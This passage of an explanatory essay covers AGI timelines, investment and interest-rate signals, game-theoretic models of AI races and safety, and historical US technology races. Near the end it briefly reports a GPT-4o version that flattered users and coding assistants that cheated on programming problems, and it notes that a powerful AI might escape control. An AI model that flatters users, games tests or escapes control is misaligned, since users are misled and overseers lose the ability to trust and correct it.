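Now suppose that customers will pay only $1 billion a year until AGI arrives and $10 billion a year afterward. The company's return then depends on when AGI arrives. It earns $32 billion if AGI arrives after two years, $14 billion after four, and $5 billion, half of what it invested, after six. The company recovers its investment only if AGI arrives within about four and a half years.

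The large technology companies are probably somewhere between these cases. Customers already want a lot of AI, and Anthropic's revenue is about $65 billion a year, but that is only a tenth of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026. The four companies have many other customers and use AI in their own products, yet spending this much still makes most sense if they expect demand to grow quickly, which they could do without expecting AGI.

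Competition can also lead companies to invest before they find either reason convincing. If Microsoft expects Amazon to build more data centres, it may build more too, for fear of losing cloud customers. Each company's spending then makes the other's look more necessary, even if neither has a firm view about AGI.

Aschenbrenner's hedge fund is the clearest example of a forecast guiding investment. He started it soon after publishing *Situational Awareness* and gave it the same name. It now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. Transformer reports that it invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, which he predicted in the essay that AI developers would need in huge quantities.

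Yet even Aschenbrenner's fund could profit if his date for AGI is wrong. A power company can sell electricity to a data centre that runs ordinary chatbots, and its plants may last for decades. A chipmaker's shares can rise because investors expect it to sell more AI chips next year. The fund's success would therefore be good evidence that he foresaw the construction boom, but much weaker evidence that AGI will arrive around 2027.

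### What interest rates can reveal

Some economists look for a belief in transformative AI in interest rates. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, so borrowers have to offer them a higher return. The standard formula, based on a 1928 model by the economist Frank Ramsey, is

r = ρ + θg

where r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ measures people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1 percent and θ is 1, expected growth of 2 percent a year gives an interest rate of 3 percent. Expected growth of 10 percent, which some people think AGI could bring, gives a rate of 11 percent.

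Long-term bond prices would react strongly to such a change. At a 3 percent interest rate, a promise of $100 in 30 years, adjusted for inflation, is worth about $41 today. If investors became certain that growth would jump to 10 percent after the first ten years, the same promise would be worth only about $9. Long-term American interest rates have stayed far too low for that, so bond investors as a group don't seem to expect an AI growth explosion with much confidence.

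This test can mislead for several reasons. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs might save more, which would push rates down even as other people expected a boom. Heavy borrowing to build data centres could push rates up without anyone expecting AGI. If only a few investors have short timelines, they may have too little money to move prices. Aschenbrenner's fund could put all its money into a bet against US government bonds and barely affect a market worth tens of trillions of dollars.

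Interest rates are also a better guide to expected growth than to expected military power. An AI system could find weaknesses in a rival's military networks years before it made the average household much richer. A defence secretary would have to take that possibility into account, but a bond investor could reasonably ignore it when pricing a 30-year loan.

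## How belief in a near deadline can speed up a race

A forecast can change what happens even if it is wrong. If two governments believe that AGI is three years away, each may hurry, which may bring AGI sooner or make it less safe. Researchers have built mathematical models of how this could work. The United States has raced to develop technology at least three times since 1939 because it feared a foreign lead.

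### How a lead pays for safety

The best-known model appears in *Racing to the precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In it, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Careful work slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.3 has a 70 percent chance of causing one.

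Suppose the leader's capability is 0.8, its rival's is 0.5, and the rival gives up nothing for safety, so its score stays at 0.5. The leader can give up at most 0.3 of its own score for safety without falling behind, which gets it to 30 percent of full safety and leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. If its lead shrinks to 0.1, that chance rises to 90 percent.

Whether a rival would drop all its precautions depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader's safety is 0.6. To win, the rival would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, which would give it a 30 percent chance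 of success. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60 percent chance of an outcome worth half as much to it. These options are equally good for the rival, so it gains nothing by reducing its safety to win.

The table applies the paper's formulas to teams whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and 2.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
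|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues found that less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. Extra teams usually raise it, although they can lower it when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities also raises the risk, because teams that know they are almost level can see that a small cut in safety could decide the race. By this reasoning, a report that China is only weeks behind could make American laboratories less careful.

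In the model, each team chooses its safety level once, and the formulas are the same whether AGI is due in 2027 or 2047. The date could still matter indirectly, because a team with six months left can change little except how much testing it does. Cutting corners would then matter more relative to skill, which the paper finds raises the risk in every case.

### When the prize is near

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes time directly in its model. Developers race towards a large prize over a number of rounds, earning a smaller income in each. Safe developers pay for their precautions, while unsafe ones move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains.

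In the model's main example, the prize is worth 10,000 points and each round brings in 4. If the race lasts 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 points a round, so speed matters far more than income. If it lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 points a round, and an unsafe developer risks a steady income for very little. Developers in the model copy whoever does well, so unsafe behaviour spreads when the prize is near, unless a setback is very likely, and safe behaviour usually spreads by itself when the prize is distant.

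When the prize is near, the effect of regulation depends on the risk. Suppose unsafe developers work one and a half times as fast as safe ones.

- **Below a 33 percent chance of a setback**, everyone gains more by taking the risk, and rules that enforce safety may do harm.
- **Between 33 and 78 percent**, the developers would be better off if all were safe, but unsafe ones keep winning, so regulation helps.
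- **Above 78 percent**, developers choose safety anyway and regulation changes nothing.

The lower limit is the risk at which a group of all-unsafe developers does as well as a group of all-safe ones. The unsafe group earns the prize 1.5 times as fast, but only if its members avoid a setback, so a one-in-three chance of a setback cancels the gain (1.5 × 2/3 = 1). The upper limit is higher because an unsafe developer also takes the whole prize from any safe rival it meets.

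Han and colleagues count only the developers' own gains and losses, so a 20 percent chance of disaster falls in the range where they would encourage risk-taking. That makes sense if the disaster is a failed product, but not if it could kill people outside the race. Their results on enforcement are more useful for AI policy. In their model, a developer caught being unsafe loses that round's income. This matters in a long race, but a developer 100 rounds from the prize would barely notice losing 4 points. They conclude that monitoring is crucial when the prize is far away, and that controlling speed is essential when it is near.

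The number of rounds is given in the model, but real developers and governments have to guess how far away the prize is. If they wrongly think it is close, they may take risks that gain them almost nothing. Han and colleagues left it to later work to study the effect of talk about how close AGI is.

### Does a near date always favour racing?

A later model has a term for the timeline. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND imagine two countries that each choose between a cautious pace and a faster, riskier one. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, both countries earn money from ordinary AI. If its rival is cautious, a country does better to stay cautious too when

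q / (1 − q) × (g − c) < k

where q is the chance that AGI arrives in a given round, g is the expected gain from a better chance of arriving first, c is the cost of the added danger, which both countries bear, and k is how much more a cautious country earns from ordinary AI.

Suppose g is 16, c is 10 and k is 1. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, the left side is about 0.7 and caution is the better choice. If the chance is 50 percent, the left side is 6 and the country races. The country switches to racing when the chance rises above one in seven, so a new forecast alone could end its restraint. This agrees with Abraham and colleagues, who conclude that cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely in any one round.

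But the formula gives the opposite result if the danger is larger than the prize. Suppose c is 20 and racing now earns 1 more a year from ordinary AI, so k is −1. At a 10 percent chance of AGI, the country races for the extra income. At 50 percent, it holds back because it would probably face the danger soon. A near date therefore strengthens whichever is larger, the hope of winning or the fear of disaster, and supporters of racing and of restraint can both be reasoning correctly from the same forecast.

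In the online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher calculates that if losing control of AI is nine times as bad as winning is good, a mutual pause is stable once the chance of losing control exceeds 10 percent. Root (2026) is more pessimistic, finding in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that the United States and China would sabotage each other, although both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated.

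Fear of disaster may no longer restrain countries once a race is under way. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, assumes that a country's rival will press ahead whatever that country does. The chance of catastrophe is then the same whether the country deploys its AI or waits, so only the prize for being first affects its decision. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which countries deploy AI even though they expect it to do more harm than good, and finds that a worse catastrophe makes this region larger.

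Tan's result holds only if waiting has no effect on the danger. If a month's delay allowed engineers to fix a fault, or persuaded the rival to delay too, the catastrophe would matter to the decision again. So Tan disagrees with Abraham and colleagues mainly about whether a rival can still be influenced. A belief that AGI is only months away could make a government stop trying to influence its rival, and it would then behave as Tan predicts.

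A government's degree of certainty also matters. Roussel and colleagues find that countries race more readily when they are certain that superintelligence is possible, especially if they are nearly level with each other. Doubt about whether anyone can win makes a pause more attractive. An official who says AGI will definitely arrive in 2028 may therefore do more to start a race than one who gives it an even chance.

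### Racing companies and racing volunteers

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between companies instead of countries. Three laboratories start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering. If they race, they take 18 months to reach AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 4 percent. Most of this difference comes from the contest to be first.

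Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and adjusted the model so that racing laboratories would match that speed, so these figures aren't forecasts. The model is better evidence about which policies would slow such a race. A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule for all laboratories, because its rivals slow down only partly. The White House accord of September 2026 would not slow the race, since it covers audits but not speed. This agrees with Han and colleagues on near prizes.

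Gan also describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when their capabilities are hidden. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of capabilities makes a race more dangerous. The results are compatible because Armstrong's teams choose once and never negotiate, whereas a company that has agreed to go slowly needs to see whether its rival is doing the same.

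Only a few researchers have watched people play such a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed more than 300 volunteers who played in pairs. A safe move advanced a player one step and an unsafe move one and a half, but unsafe moves raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, contrary to what the researchers expected. A player's general taste for risk did not predict unsafe moves either.

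In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, an opponent's unsafe move nearly doubled the odds that a player would make one in the next round. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, although this effect was weaker and depended on how the data were analysed. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. The researchers also didn't vary how near the end of the race seemed, so the effect of a deadline remains untested.

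*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that most existing models describe a race in which the winner takes everything. If rivals can copy a breakthrough within months, or if using the technology widely matters more than developing it first, there is less temptation to cut corners and less benefit from a common limit.

### The security dilemma

Countries can race even if neither wants to dominate the other. The political scientist Robert Jervis described the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety can make another feel less safe. The other state can't tell whether the first state's new weapons are for defence, so it assumes the worst and builds more of its own. The first state then takes this as proof that it was right to worry.

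AI makes the problem worse in one respect, since outsiders can't count it the way they count missiles. A satellite can photograph a new data centre in Texas, but the picture doesn't show whether the chips inside will be used to answer customers' questions, defend American networks or search for weaknesses in Chinese ones.

Belief in a near deadline can also speed up a race by leaving a government too little time to find out how strong its rival is. A government that fears a rival will have a weapon in 15 years can spend two years on spying and diplomacy before deciding whether to build its own. If it expects the weapon in two years, it may have to start building at once and find out later whether the fear was justified. In the three cases below, American officials acted before they knew how strong their rival was.

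### Three earlier races

| Feared rival | Forecast | American response | What came out later |
|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | 1942: Germany might be a year ahead | Manhattan Project, about $2 billion | Germany had spent roughly $2 million and had no working reactor |
| Soviet long-range missiles | Early 1960: 140 to 200 in place by mid-1961 | 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 Polaris submarines | 10 to 25 launchers, by a September 1961 estimate; later accounts say four |
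| Japan's Fifth Generation computers | 1983: Japan could lead the world in computing in the 1990s | Strategic Computing Initiative, about $1 billion over ten years | Japan spent about $400 million and never sold the machines widely |

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt the following August that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czech mines. In May 1942 James Conant, one of the leaders of the American effort, thought the Germans might be as much as a year ahead. The Americans therefore built huge plants for several methods of making bomb material at once, rather than wait to learn which would work best.

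That same year, German officials decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and kept the work small. American investigators learned this from papers they captured in Strasbourg in November 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards, but nearly everyone else stayed. The forecast of a German bomb had started the project, but work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States tested its first bomb two months later and then used the bomb against Japan. Soviet spies inside the project also helped Moscow build its own bomb, so the American effort to beat Germany sped up the Soviet program.

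The missile gap is the clearest example of the security dilemma. In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, a panel told President Eisenhower that Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground by 1959. It recommended about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, more than a year's defence budget. Eisenhower rejected most of it. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, but his defence secretary told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap. The next month Kennedy still asked Congress for about $1.3 billion more for Polaris submarines.

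Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged the fear of a missile gap by boasting that Soviet factories turned out missiles like sausages. After American officials announced that they were far ahead, he secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for the Soviet Union's real disadvantage. A gap did appear a decade after Americans first feared it. By 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,600 long-range missiles on land and the United States had 1,054. Historians disagree about how much of the Soviet buildup was a response to the American one.

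In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason and understand speech. The American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a 1983 book that Japan might take over the industry. That year the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started the Strategic Computing Initiative, with plans for a driverless military vehicle and an AI assistant for pilots. DARPA officials had wanted a large computing programme anyway, and the Japanese threat helped them win Congress's support. Neither country reached its main goals for AI, and the competition did not escalate dangerously, since Japan was an ally competing for customers.

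In all three cases Americans overestimated their rival, but the cases are well known partly because the fears were wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often such forecasts are exaggerated. American intelligence also underestimated the Soviet Union in the summer of 1949, when it thought the Soviets would most probably have an atomic bomb in 1953. They tested one in August 1949. The three cases do show that a programme can continue long after the forecast behind it has failed.

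### The case for going faster

Sarah Kreps thinks a faster and more open race could be safer. She compares the uncertain years before AGI to those from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty about nuclear weapons contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, getting through the period before AGI faster would leave less time for such mistakes.

Kreps also thinks AGI could help prevent wars. A president considering a blockade could use it to predict how the other side would interpret the move and what might follow. If both governments used similar simulations, they would be less likely to misunderstand each other. She accepts that the systems could make errors and that governments might trust them too much.

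Kreps argues for both openness and speed, but the missile gap supports only openness. Satellite photographs ended the fear by showing how few missiles the Soviet Union had, whereas faster American production gave Khrushchev more reason to hurry. Kreps herself admits that a country may lose by being open while its rival hides. She also expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years. If it is three years away, the uncertain period will be short anyway, so there is less to gain by shortening it.

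A better argument for competition is that it leads governments to fund useful things. After the Soviet Union launched its satellite, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act of 1958, which provided about a billion dollars for student loans and for teaching science, mathematics and languages. The Strategic Computing Initiative supported research on speech recognition and on computers with many processors, both of which later became important, though it didn't produce a practical driverless vehicle. Politicians might not have approved either programme without a foreign rival.

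These benefits came from spending more, though, and didn't require anyone to skip safety checks. Economists have found that competition encourages innovation only up to a point, after which more competition can discourage firms from investing. The AI industry already plans to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so fear of China probably adds less useful research now than fear of Japan did in 1983.

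### Where the comparisons fail

A country can keep thousands of atomic bombs in storage, where they do nothing until someone decides to use them. An AI system is useful only when it is running, and laboratories use their newest models to build the next ones. If a powerful AI might escape control, building and testing it could be as dangerous as using it. This makes an AI race riskier than a missile race that ends with the missiles unused in their silos.

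AI companies also face commercial pressure to hurry. Germany had no customers to lose when it abandoned its atomic bomb project, and the United States could have stopped its own in 1945 at little commercial cost. OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete for business if Washington and Beijing both lost interest in AGI, so ending the fear of China would remove only part of the pressure.

Inspection would also be harder because armies and businesses use much the same AI systems. In the same collection as Kreps, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose that leading governments and companies agree to mark military AI, for example with special hardware, so that outsiders can tell it from civilian AI.

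In one respect, governments know more about AI than they did about Soviet missiles. Chinese companies publish many of their best models, and British and American testers can measure them within weeks, whereas no American could test a German bomb design in 1942. These tests should prevent large mistakes about published Chinese models, but not about a secret one.

The Fifth Generation project is also a poor guide, because its designers promised abilities that the computers of the 1980s couldn't deliver. Today's fears have a much stronger basis, since AI models already write software and prove theorems.

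### Have laboratories cut safety work to keep up?

Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on preparing for AGI, argued in 2025 that companies were giving outsiders less time to test new models. Around 2023, he writes, companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months. By 2025, he says, outside testers typically had between a few days and a few weeks.

Companies may have become quicker with practice. Brundage accepts that this explains some of the change but says better testing should also have caught more faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and customers found that popular coding assistants cheated on programming problems. His reply is reasonable but not conclusive, since newer models do more and may have more faults.

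OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. This shows that they expected competition to put pressure on safety, but not that any of them had used the exception. Tan adds that several safety researchers, including members of an OpenAI team working on the control of superintelligence, left leading laboratories in 2024, saying that release dates were taking priority over safety. They knew the work well, although people who resign in protest may not be typical of their colleagues.

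Two apparent counterexamples at least partly fit the race models. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 despite strong competition, but it could wait because its model was ahead. In September the heads of several leading laboratories asked for a slowdown, but they wanted everyone to slow down together.

None of this evidence shows that fear of China led a laboratory to test less. Brundage describes pressure mainly from other American companies, which release competing models within weeks of each other. A longer lead over China would do little to relieve that pressure unless the government also required American laboratories to use the extra time on safety work.
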